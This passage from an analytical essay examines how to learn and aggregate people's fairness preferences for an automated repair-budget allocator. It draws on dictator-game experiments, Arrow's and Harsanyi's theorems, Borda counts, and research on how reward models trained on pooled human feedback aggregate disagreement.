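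People might also choose selfishly because they expect others to. Before learning the outcome, dictators who depended on other people's data guessed what a forest trained only on that data would choose in three games. For each additional selfish choice they predicted, their own share of selfish choices was about 9 percentage points higher. The link was strongest among those training a forest for another pair, at 13.5 points, and not significant among those supplying 1% of the data, at 5.3 points. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people use others' selfishness to justify their own only when they are responsible for the result. But the 13.5-point and 5.3-point links don't differ significantly. Selfish people may also assume that others are like themselves, especially since they guessed after making their own choices.

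### Turning down money to teach fairness

Everyone in these experiments was training an algorithm, so neither experiment shows how the students would have chosen if they had not been. In the five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants decided whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game. Some knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers, while others did not train one.

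The participants who were training the AI rejected more unfair offers than those who were not. They gave up money to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not face the AI themselves. When they played again later, knowing that their answers would no longer train anything, they still rejected more unfair offers than the others.

This result does not necessarily contradict the one from Frankfurt, where some people who trained an algorithm became more selfish, because the two studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not, whereas Klockmann and colleagues compared people who had more influence over the training with people who had less. Both results would make sense if people try to set a good example when they feel responsible for what the algorithm learns, and make less effort when others supply much of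 the data.

Suppose Anna's β is 0.25. In the choice between (940, 150) and (800, 510), the selfish option scores 742.5 and the generous one 727.5, so she would normally choose selfishly. If she is the only teacher and setting a good example is worth 50 points to her, the generous option wins by 35. If she supplies only 1% of the data and the value of her example shrinks in proportion, to half a point, she chooses the selfish option again. Her concern for the receiver is the same throughout, but an algorithm without a term for teaching would infer a β above 0.28 when she is the only teacher and below 0.28 when she is one of many.

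On this account, people who train an algorithm alone are unusually generous, and people who share the training behave more normally. The Zurich students studied by Bruhin and colleagues, who weren't training anything, provide a rough check. Their average β was also about 0.25, which supports this account. But their average α was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of dictators who trained a forest alone and above the −0.05 of those who shared the training. The two groups of students also differed in city, year and payment, so the comparison can't show whether responsibility made people more generous than usual or sharing it made them less so. A group in Frankfurt whose choices trained nothing could have shown which.

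The wish to teach fairness can also shift the estimates in opposite directions in different games. Suppose Anna is offered 2 euros out of 10 in the ultimatum game. Accepting gives (2, 8) and rejecting gives (0, 0), so rejecting scores higher only if α is below −1/3, as in Charness and Rabin's choice with the same proportions. If Anna rejects the offer to teach an AI that 2 euros is too little, an algorithm will estimate that she is envious. In a dictator game, she would give more for the same reason, and the algorithm would estimate that she is generous.

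### What the software would be measuring

If the housing association asked a hundred tenants to play dictator games and told them how it would use their choices, each tenant would supply about 1% of the data. Going by the Frankfurt results, they would probably choose more selfishly than if each were training software that learned only from that tenant's choices. The association could get different estimates from the same tenants by changing its plans for the data. Collecting more choices would not fix this, because every choice would still come from someone who knew those plans.

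Tenants would also think about how the software's decisions might affect them. Someone who expects always to live in the building with the better roof may teach the software differently from someone who could move next door. Results from the group that might switch roles for the extra payment suggest that the possibility of changing places could matter more than the money involved would justify.

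A shift in the estimates doesn't always change the decision. In three of the six games from which Klockmann and colleagues drew the forest's 31st choice, the selfish option paid both players more. In the other three, generosity cost so much that even the highest average weights in either experiment would lead to the selfish option; in one of these games, the generous choice required a β above 0.59. Software that used any group's average weights would therefore have chosen the selfish option in all six games. The association should therefore check which of its own decisions would change if β were 0.39 instead of 0.25.

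Hiding the training from tenants would avoid the shift, but it would also deceive them. Klockmann and colleagues point to a 2021 European Union proposal that would require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They argue for making people's responsibility more visible and for adding explicit moral rules to what a system learns. Reminding tenants of their responsibility might make them more generous, which would also affect the estimates.

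Measuring the shift would be more informative. The association could randomly assign tenants to three groups. The first group's choices would train nothing, each tenant in the second would train separate software, and the third group's choices would be pooled for training. The association would tell each group how its choices would be used, then compare the groups' average weights. With about 30 tenants in each group, it would probably detect only a large difference, so it would need several hundred. Treiman and colleagues found that people can continue to act as teachers after the training has stopped, so each tenant should either be in only one group or start with the choices that train nothing.

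## Which preferences should count when a system decides for other people?

Even if the housing association has measured that shift and now has estimates of each tenant's α and β that aren't affected by tenants trying to teach the software, it can't use them directly. Both weights compare a tenant's own payoff with someone else's, and software that divides a budget between other people has no payoff of its own.

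### A formula with an empty seat

Suppose the software has to divide 10 euros between Ben and Carl, using the average weights of Bruhin and colleagues' Zurich students, a β of 0.25 and an α of 0.09. The programmer has to enter either Ben's or Carl's payoff as the formula's "own payoff". If the programmer enters Ben's, the software gives Ben all 10 euros, because his euros count three times as much as Carl's while he is ahead. If the programmer enters Carl's, the software gives Carl all 10 euros.

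The programmer could instead score each division from both positions and add the scores. The richer person's position contributes (1 − β) × richer + β × poorer, and the poorer person's contributes (1 − α) × poorer + α × richer, so the total is

score = (1 − β + α) × richer person's payoff + (1 + β − α) × poorer person's payoff

With the students' weights, the richer person's euros count 0.84 and the poorer person's 1.16. The software now splits the 10 euros equally, whichever name comes first. But this assumes that people make the same trade-off between two strangers as they do between a stranger and themselves. To check that, we need choices by spectators, who divide money between others and gain nothing, as well as by stakeholders, whose own payoff is involved. (Dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair were close to being spectators, but most of their choices also set their own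 pay.)

### What spectators consider fair

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited 1,334 online workers and 2,000 spectators, half American and half Norwegian. In each pair of workers, one started with 6 dollars and the other with nothing. A spectator then made one decision about how much to move from one worker to the other, and the workers received the resulting amounts.

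Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided which worker got the 6 dollars, and others learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had also decided, but every dollar they gave to the unlucky worker took two from the lucky one.

| Share who divided the money equally | Lottery | Productivity | Lottery, with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
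| Norwegians | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

The score built from the students' weights fails here in two ways. First, in the version with a cost, leaving the workers with (6, 0) scores 5.04 and an equal division of (2, 2) scores only 4, so the software would leave the money where it was. Even the weights of Bruhin and colleagues' strong altruists narrowly favour (6, 0). Most spectators chose (2, 2), although it destroyed a third of the money. Some of this gap may come from comparing Zurich students with the general public of two other countries. That difference in populations does not explain the second failure, which is that the score cannot account for equal divisions being so much rarer when one worker had produced more. The payoffs were the same in both versions, as in List's experiment with earned money, so no values of α and β can explain the change.

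Almås and colleagues use a formula that has no place for an own payoff:

utility = −(f/2) × (share − fair share)² − c × share

Here "share" is the part of the total that goes to the worker who started with nothing, f is how much the spectator cares about fairness, and c is the cost of redistribution. The spectator's best choice is the fair share minus c/f, so when redistribution is free, spectators choose what they consider fair. That can depend on where the inequality came from. Egalitarians want an equal division whether it came from a lottery or from a difference in productivity. Meritocrats want an equal division after a lottery, but would give the more productive worker more when productivity made the difference. Libertarians, as Almås and colleagues use the word, would leave the money with whoever got it first.

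Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at an estimated 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. Libertarians made up 29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians, while egalitarians made up 15.3% and 35.6%. These estimates come from comparing groups of people who each made one choice. An egalitarian and a meritocrat would both choose an equal division after a lottery, so the association would need to show Anna both cases to learn which she is.

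### Luck, choice and merit

Inequality can also come from risks that people chose to take. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl can each take 4 euros or toss a coin for 10 euros or nothing. Carl takes the 4 euros. Anna and Ben toss, and Anna wins while Ben loses. One view is that everybody had the same opportunities, so nobody owes Ben anything. Another is that Ben should get something because he ended up with nothing. A third is that Anna should share her winnings with Ben, since only luck separates them, but Carl should not have to pay for a gamble he declined.

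In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied such cases. Many participants considered only whether opportunities were equal, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards, and many distinguished between differences due to luck and differences due to choices. This was true of both stakeholders and spectators, so stakeholders' choices also reflect what they think is fair, but their views are harder to infer. If Anna keeps her 10 euros, she may believe in equal opportunities or she may just want the money, whereas a spectator who lets her keep them has only the first reason.

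A repair budget raises the same issue. One building's roof may leak because of a storm and another's because the tenants ignored a blocked gutter for years. Many people would treat these cases differently, but a β learned from windfalls doesn't include any information about who was responsible for the damage.

What people count as merit is less clear. The spectators in Almås and colleagues' study knew who had produced more, but not who had worked harder, so their choices don't measure the effect of effort. According to *The talent paradox* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), Bartling and colleagues found that Americans accept inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after allowing for beliefs about how far people control either. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct their judgments of merit for circumstances that shaped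 someone's choices, because they can't be sure what that person would have done in equal circumstances. A system that learned from spectators would learn these habits. If a building's tenants had not dealt with the gutter because they had no ladder and nobody answered their calls, the system might still treat them as less deserving.

Spectators have no money at stake, but their own place in society may still influence them. Almås and colleagues measured inequality by the gap between the two workers as a share of the total, which is 0 for an equal division and 1 if one worker gets everything. Americans left an average gap of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. Americans with more education left more inequality than those with less, which could be a sign of self-interest, though there was no such difference in Norway. In another experiment, MBA students left more inequality than the American public,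 and adding a cost to redistribution raised the students' figure by 0.20 but barely changed the public's. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that countries differ mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Removing self-interest therefore doesn't produce one impartial answer for a system to learn, and the association would still have to decide whose impartial judgment it wanted.

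### Choosing before knowing one's place

Another way to keep people from favouring themselves is to put them behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five online experiments with 2,508 people. Participants harvested trees for money in groups of four. The other three members were bots, though participants usually believed they were people. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the players in the worst fields or maximise the total harvest by helping those in the best fields. Some participants already knew which field was theirs when they chose, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing.

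In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the two largest experiments, with about 890 people each, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. If 40% of people who knew their field chose it, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 63% of people behind the veil did.

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would put the worst-off first, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. A selfish person with an equal chance of each field would choose as Harsanyi predicted, because the largest total also gives the highest expected payoff. But a selfish person who dislikes risk might choose as Rawls predicted. Weidinger and colleagues therefore compared attitudes to risk with concern for fairness as explanations for people's choices. In the first experiment,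 attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness when people explained their choices accounted for 51.2%.

This comparison favours fairness more than it should. People explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off can easily describe that as fair. The veil also had a barely significant effect when participants knew the others were bots and so had nobody to be fair to. It had no significant effect when the principles were called only "A" and "B" and participants had to read their consequences off a chart. The plain descriptions may have helped people think about fairness, or they may have hinted at the better answer.

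Weidinger and colleagues also gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second experiment, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more under the other principle. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest total, the figures were 29% and 33%. This suggests that the veil produces judgments people stand by when their interests change, at least if they chose to help the worst-off. But the new round was hypothetical, so participants gave up no earnings by repeating their choice.

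### Respecting someone else's attitude to risk

People can also disagree about which outcome is good for them. The association might replace an old boiler now, or spend the money elsewhere and gamble that the boiler will last the winter. Cautious tenants would want the new boiler even if the gamble were better on average.

*Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk* (Ballyk, 2025) studied how far people take account of such differences. Students in Toronto made 41 choices between a 50% chance of $10 and a certain amount, which rose from $0 to $10 in steps of 25 cents. In one part, each choice applied to both the student and an anonymous recipient. The student could choose either option outright or defer to the recipient's preference.

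Of the 96 dictators in the main analysis, 43% deferred to the recipient at least once. Those who did typically deferred in 10 of the 41 choices, a range of 2.50 dollars. (The article swaps this figure with the one for dictators who deferred at least twice, which is 3.50 dollars.) Most deferred within a range around their own preference. Among those who deferred, 8 of the 13 who were risk-averse did so only to recipients who were also risk-averse or were neutral, and 11 of the 15 who liked risk did so only to recipients who also liked risk or were neutral.

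These dictators had to live with the result, so it is understandable that they gave way only within limits. Software has no money at stake in the boiler and no reason to share those limits. If it copied the dictators, it would respect Anna's caution only when the people it had learned from were cautious too. Ballyk's results describe how people compromise when they share an outcome, so a system that decides for others would do better to learn Anna's attitude to risk from her directly.

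### How generosity can be held against the generous

Perhaps the association should avoid judging what is fair and just give tenants as much as possible of what they want. Suppose it adds up their utilities. Anna's utility is her own payoff plus half of Ben's, and Ben's is only his own payoff. The sum is

(Anna's payoff + 0.5 × Ben's payoff) + Ben's payoff = Anna's payoff + 1.5 × Ben's payoff

Ben's euros now count one and a half times as much as Anna's, so the software gives him all of any fixed sum. Anna would have paid up to 50 cents for Ben to get a euro, but the software will take up to 1.50 euros from her to give him one. She loses because she is more generous than he is, and if both cared equally about each other, the weights would be equal again.

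The result also depends on how we write down Anna's preferences. In the two-weight formula, her weights must add up to 1, so her utility is 2/3 of her own payoff plus 1/3 of Ben's. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but when we add Ben's utility, his payoff gets a weight of 4/3 and hers gets 2/3, so his counts twice as much. Her choices show only the ratio between her two weights, so we can't tell from them which sum is right.

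Envy has the opposite effect. If Ben's utility is his own payoff minus half of Anna's, and Anna's utility is unchanged, her payoff counts 0.5 in the sum and his still counts 1.5. The software would give Ben's payoff three times the weight of Anna's because she wishes him well and he resents her. In a larger building, a popular tenant would get repairs sooner than an unpopular one with the same leak.

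### Should envy and spite count?

Harsanyi thought that morality should maximise people's satisfaction, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he argued for leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Ben can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Anna. Ben's other preferences still count as much as anybody's.

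One objection to ignoring envy is that envious people suffer. If Ben is miserable whenever Anna has more, a theory about satisfaction seems to need a further reason for ignoring his misery. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is willing to have AI systems ignore sadism but finds envy harder, because so much of people's satisfaction depends on how they compare with others.

Some tenants with a negative α may think that the other person's lead is unfair, rather than envy it. Most spectators in the costly lottery also reduced the richer worker's payoff, by more than the poorer worker gained, and they had no payoff of their own that could make them envious. If the software deleted every negative weight as spite, it would also delete judgments about fairness.

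To leave out envy but keep altruism, the software must also tell them apart, and even perfect estimates of α and β aren't enough to do that. In the earlier example, where altruism and envy cancel out, removing the envy would raise α from 0 to 2/7. But someone who makes the same choices out of guilt alone has no envy to remove, so their α would stay at 0.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what others get. He objected to counting external preferences, whether hostile or kind. If people who never swim want a pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from the admirers' preferences as well as their own. This double counting violates the utilitarian principle that everybody counts for one.

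The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that counting the admirer's preference counts nobody twice. The admirer and the swimmer each have their own preference, and ignoring the admirer's would mean counting the admirer for less than one. Hart has a point if the sum is a kind of vote about what should happen, because then Anna's opinion on Ben's repairs is as much hers as her opinion on her own. Dworkin has the better case if the sum is meant to measure how well each person's own life is going, because Anna's kindness doesn't make Ben's leak any worse. Even then, personal and external preferences are hard to tell apart, since a parent's life can go badly because a child's does. Dworkin himself thought the two were often too entangled to separate, and used this to argue for rights that no sum of preferences could override.

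His proposal is awkward for this method because excluding external preferences reduces each tenant's utility to their own payoff, so α and β drop out. The association could have skipped the dictator games, since it would discard their measure of how much tenants care about one another. The games remain useful if read as evidence of what tenants think a fair rule would be, but spectators provide better evidence of that.

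In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that filtering what goes into a collective decision can be a way of respecting people, because the grounds for filtering can come from their own preferences. Someone may have preferences they wish they didn't have, and may want different things as a citizen than as a private person. If Ben envies Anna but is ashamed of it, ignoring his envy would follow his own wishes. The association would at least have to ask him, because if he is not ashamed, this argument doesn't justify ignoring his envy, and a programmer who ignores it anyway is imposing a value of their own.

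### Judgments and norms

If the association asks tenants, it could ask about the decision itself. Instead of "What would you give your neighbour?", it could ask how to weigh urgent repairs against cheap ones, and whether it should matter who caused the damage. Tan and colleagues make a related objection, that current methods of training AI on human feedback confuse judgments about a particular norm with what people prefer all things considered. Anna can judge that Ben's building should come first and still wish that hers did.

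Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A doctor, for example, shouldn't treat popular patients first, however many people would like that. Similarly, the norms for someone who allocates repairs might require them to deal with danger before discomfort, ignore who likes whom, and explain their decisions. Such norms would exclude Ben's envy and the bonus he gets from Anna's kindness without anyone having to measure them. The association would also need to decide only what tenants may expect from whoever handles the repairs, not what they want in life as a whole.

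However, roles leave many questions open. Two sensible tenants can agree that danger comes first but disagree about whether a building that caused its own leak should wait. The 60-country results suggest that such disagreements are deep. Existing norms can also be unjust, and in a negotiation the tenants who are confident, organised or free in the evenings may get their way. Tan and colleagues favour procedures based on agreement partly because people's values diverge, but this divergence also makes agreement harder to reach.

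### Can judgments be as honest as choices?

Judgments have the same weakness as survey answers, because people give up nothing by stating them. A tenant can say that the neediest building should come first while privately sure that theirs is the neediest. Dictators give up real money when they are generous, which is the main argument for learning from behaviour. The alternatives are weaker on this point. Spectators decide about real money, but it is never theirs, and the participants who kept to their principle in the harvesting game gave up only a hypothetical bonus.

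There is some evidence that spectators' choices are sincere. In both countries, spectators who left more inequality between the workers were also more opposed to equalising incomes in society. But this links a choice only to an opinion, and a person can be consistent in both without giving up any money for either.

Sacrifice is evidence of how much someone cares, but it can't show that they are right about what others should get. Even a tenant who pays a lot to lower a neighbour's payoff is sincere. The association could look for both sincerity and impartiality by having tenants of one estate decide real repair disputes on another, where they would gain nothing from the outcome. To find out how strongly they held their view, it could let them spend part of their participation fee to have their decision carried out. It could then compare the decisions people would pay for with the ones they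 made for free. It would have to allow for income, because 5 euros is a larger sacrifice for some tenants than for others.

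## How can many people's preferences be combined into one decision?

Once the association has settled which preferences count, it still has many tenants and only one budget. A case with 100 tenants and two options is enough to show the difficulty. The association pairs each tenant with a stranger from outside the estate, and it must choose the same division for all 100 pairs:

- Option X gives the tenant 8 euros and the stranger 2.
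- Option Y gives them 6 euros each.

In the two-weight formula, X scores 8 − 6β for a tenant and Y scores 6, so a tenant prefers Y if their β is above 1/3. Suppose 55 tenants have a β of 0 and prefer X, by 8 to 6. The other 45 have a β of 0.8 and prefer Y, by 6 to 3.2.

| Procedure | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score both options with the average β, 0.36 | 5.84 | 6 | Y |
| Take a majority vote | 55 | 45 | X |
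| Add up everyone's utilities | 584 | 600 | Y |
| Double the first group's utilities, then add | 1,024 | 930 | X |

The procedures give different results even though the software has every tenant's exact β. Averaging the β values selects Y, although no tenant has a β near 0.36. A majority vote selects X, and would do so even if the 45 tenants in the minority cared ten times as much about the result as the 55 in the majority.

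### Why choices don't settle how much each person counts

The last two rows of the table describe the same tenants. If we double all of a selfish tenant's utilities, X scores 16 and Y scores 12, and the tenant still chooses X. We therefore can't learn from any of this tenant's choices whether 8 and 6 or 16 and 12 are the right numbers. The scale doesn't affect one person's choices, but when we add up different people's utilities, it determines how much each person counts.

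Other scales seem just as natural. If every tenant's own euro counts as 1, a tenant with a β of 0.8 counts a stranger's euro as 4, and the totals are 1,160 for X and 1,680 for Y. If we instead score each tenant's preferred option as 1 and the other as 0, the sum becomes a majority vote and selects X.

Choice noise does not provide a common scale, even though people choose more consistently when they care more, because doubling someone's utilities has the same effect on the logit rule as halving their noise scale. If the association assumed that everybody had a noise scale of 1, a tenant who read the screen carefully would count for more than one who was distracted by a child, even if both cared equally.

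The association can either use only each tenant's ranking of the options, or compare tenants' utilities anyway and defend the comparison on other grounds.

### Rankings alone, and Arrow's theorem

With two options, rankings are enough for a majority vote. With three, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose the association adds option Z, which gives the tenant 5 euros and the stranger 15, and asks three tenants with these weights:

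| | β | α | Score of X (8, 2) | Score of Y (6, 6) | Score of Z (5, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 0 | 5.6 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Carl | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Anna and Carl prefer Y to X, Anna and Ben prefer X to Z, and Ben and Carl prefer Z to Y, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the association votes on one pair first and then puts the winner against the remaining option, whoever chooses the first pair decides the result.

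The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, and everyone ranks all the options. Arrow considered rules that turn these rankings into one group ranking, with ties allowed but no cycles. He proved that no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

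1. **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
4. **No dictator:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

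Every way out gives up something:

| Way out | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on every pair | A group ranking without cycles |
| Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Allowing only certain kinds of preferences | Unrestricted domain |
| Always following one tenant | No dictator |
| Declaring all options tied | Unanimity |
| Adding up utilities | The restriction to rankings |

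In a Borda count, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a weaker form of independence that this rule satisfies, in which the result between two options may also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. A third option can therefore change which of the two wins. Suppose the 100 tenants also have an option W, which gives both people 5 euros. The 55 selfish tenants rank the options X, Y, W and the other 45 rank them Y, W, X, so Y gets 145 points, X gets 110 and W gets 45. Without W, X would win by 55 to 45, so adding an option that nobody prefers to Y makes Y the winner.

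### When people differ along one line

Cycles disappear if people's preferences are what economists call single-peaked. Suppose the tenants are choosing what share of the budget, from 0% to 100%, to spend on the worst building. Their preferences are single-peaked if each tenant has a favourite share and likes other shares less the further they are from it in either direction. If we line up the tenants by their favourite share, the middle tenant's favourite beats every other share in a majority vote. Against a higher share, it gets the votes of the middle tenant and everyone on the lower side, who together are more than half of the tenants. The same argument works against a lower share.

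Majority voting also avoids cycles if tenants differ only in β and no option leaves them behind. For any two options, the difference in score changes in a straight line as β rises, so all the tenants who prefer the first option are on one side of some threshold. Whichever side contains the middle tenant has the majority. Majority voting therefore ranks the options as that tenant would, and one person's ranking can't contain a cycle. X wins because the middle β among the 100 tenants is 0.

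Anna, Ben and Carl differ in α as well, and that was enough to produce a cycle. Describing each of them with a single weight would have hidden this conflict without resolving it.

### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

John Harsanyi took the second way out in 1955, by considering preferences between risky options. His theorem assumes that each person has consistent preferences between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of a new boiler, meaning that they prefer the lottery with the highest expected utility on some scale. It also assumes that the group's preferences are consistent in the same sense, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If the group must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, all the weights can be positive.

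This is a strong argument for adding utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Choices between lotteries determine each tenant's utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, so a weight of 2 on one scale means the same as a weight of 1 on a scale with numbers twice as large. For the 100 tenants, if each of the 45 has a weight of 1, X wins if each selfish tenant's weight exceeds about 1.15. The theorem allows either result, so someone has to argue for the weights.

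One can also reject the assumption that the group should treat risk as an individual does. Suppose Anna and Ben both need the only available boiler, would gain the same utility from it, and have equal weight. The weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether the association gives the boiler to Anna or tosses a coin. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

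### What training on pooled data does

Many AI developers combine preferences without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of replies, and an algorithm fits one reward function to all the comparisons as if they came from a single noisy chooser. The usual model of that chooser is the logit rule, called the Bradley–Terry model in this setting.

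Suppose the 100 tenants make no mistakes, so 45% choose Y over X. An algorithm that assumes one β and a noise scale of 1 will estimate β as 0.30, which selects X. If the tenants instead choose between (10, 4) and (8, 6), 45% again choose the generous option, but the estimate is now 0.45, which selects Y over X. If the algorithm uses both games and also estimates the noise scale, the best fit is a β of 0 and a noise scale of about 10. This fit describes one selfish chooser who makes many mistakes, and it treats the deliberate choices of 45 people as noise.

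*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such training does in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who made each comparison. The learned scores rank the options by Borda count if the data are unlimited, pairs are drawn evenly from all the options, and the algorithm may give each option any score. In the example with W, the algorithm would rank Y above X although most tenants prefer X.

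A Borda count usually gives the same ranking as average utility if the hidden differences between people affect every option independently and in the same way. It can go wrong when a few people care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine asking users of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from poor families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who are well off, because they find it a nuisance, and 20 to the rest. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

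The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an option with that option's position in their own ranking, so extreme utilities count for less than they would in a sum. This hurts the poorer students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with very strong opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can identify the option with the highest average utility from any number of comparisons, as the doubled scale suggested.

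Pooling also rewards people for misreporting what they want. If the 55 selfish tenants pretend to prefer W (5, 5) to Y (6, 6), X gets 110 points, W gets 100 and Y gets 90, so their favorite, X, wins. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks one winner from rankings will sometimes reward a false ranking if at least three options can win and no single person always decides the outcome.

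Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score, so that disagreement becomes visible. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Given pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. When they judged each reply by the low end of its range, the best version of their method preferred the harmful reply in 13% of cases, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

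The link to the Borda count also depends on which pairs people compare. Stanford warns that companies may collect more comparisons of some kinds of replies, such as long or controversial ones, and that this changes the implicit voting rule. The association would have the same problem if its software showed tenants some divisions far more often than others.

### A reward that everyone would reject

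The Borda result assumes that the algorithm can score each option freely. Real systems must also score options that nobody has compared, so they calculate the score from an option's features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), each option has a list of numbers as features and the reward is a weighted sum of them, as it is in the two-weight formula when the tenant is ahead. The article tests such rewards against two conditions:

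- **Pareto optimality** is Arrow's unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, A must get the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency** requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a reward of this form can produce it, the rule must choose that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that the standard training method can violate both, and so can any method in a broad family that includes it. The first failure is more surprising, and we can reproduce it with the 100 tenants. Suppose they compare (8, 8), (11, 4) and (12, 2). The 55 selfish tenants prefer (12, 2) to (11, 4) and (11, 4) to (8, 8), and the other 45 rank the three in the opposite order. An algorithm then fits a reward with one weight for the tenant's euros and one for the stranger's, and either weight can be negative. The options total 16, 15 and 14 euros, so the majority happens to prefer smaller totals,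 and the best fit sets both weights to about −0.13. The software would therefore rank (9, 9) below (8, 8), although all 100 tenants prefer (9, 9).

More comparisons don't necessarily help. If we add the option (8.001, 8.001) and have everyone compare it with the other three, the best fit still ranks it below (8, 8), because one tiny improvement, even a unanimous one, influences the weights too little compared with the disputes over larger amounts. The two-weight formula with β between 0 and 1 avoids this error because it always gives a higher score when both people get more money. But fitting it to the three original options would give a β of 0 and a great deal of noise, and would again treat 45 people's preferences as errors.

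Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width from two upwards. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they restore unanimity by changing the data. The comparisons must cover all directions evenly, so that no trade-off between the features is more common than another, and the size of the difference between the two options must be the same in every comparison. The learned reward then respects unanimity even for options that nobody compared. The proof assumes an idealised, continuous set of comparisons, and unanimity can fail again if the differences vary in size.

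Majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% another, majority consistency requires the system to follow the 51% completely, and to switch sides if two people in a hundred change their minds. In many cases something in between seems better.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, approach the problem from the other side. They impose both conditions and measure how far the reward must depart from a weighted sum to meet them, by allowing each option a correction of its own. If majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majority comparisons to break it, but never a unanimous one. The corrected reward always satisfies both conditions. But a correction exists only for options in the data, so a system facing a new option has to use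 the weighted sum alone. Their version of that sum broke 16% fewer of the unanimous and majority preferences in a dataset of real annotators than the standard method did. (They also note an error in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which can be corrected without changing the result.)

According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues satisfied both conditions in 2025 by training on majority preferences, but only for rewards that can score each option freely. Each fix has requirements that ordinary training data may not meet. It would be simpler for the association to check the learned reward against cases where everyone agrees, such as more repairs for both buildings at no extra cost.

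### A separate model for each group

The 55 and the 45 disagree so clearly that a single model represents neither. Studies of how people differ suggest that a few types of people describe many choices well, so the software could learn one model for each type. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks that involve a series of actions.

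Their algorithm separates what a value means from how much it matters. It asks each agent which of two courses of action better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which one the agent prefers overall. It uses the answers about each value to learn one shared measure of that value, and the overall preferences to learn several sets of weights on the values. It repeatedly assigns each agent to the set that best predicts that agent's preferences, then adjusts each set to fit the agents assigned to it. Finally, it learns a way of acting for each group of agents assigned to the same set.

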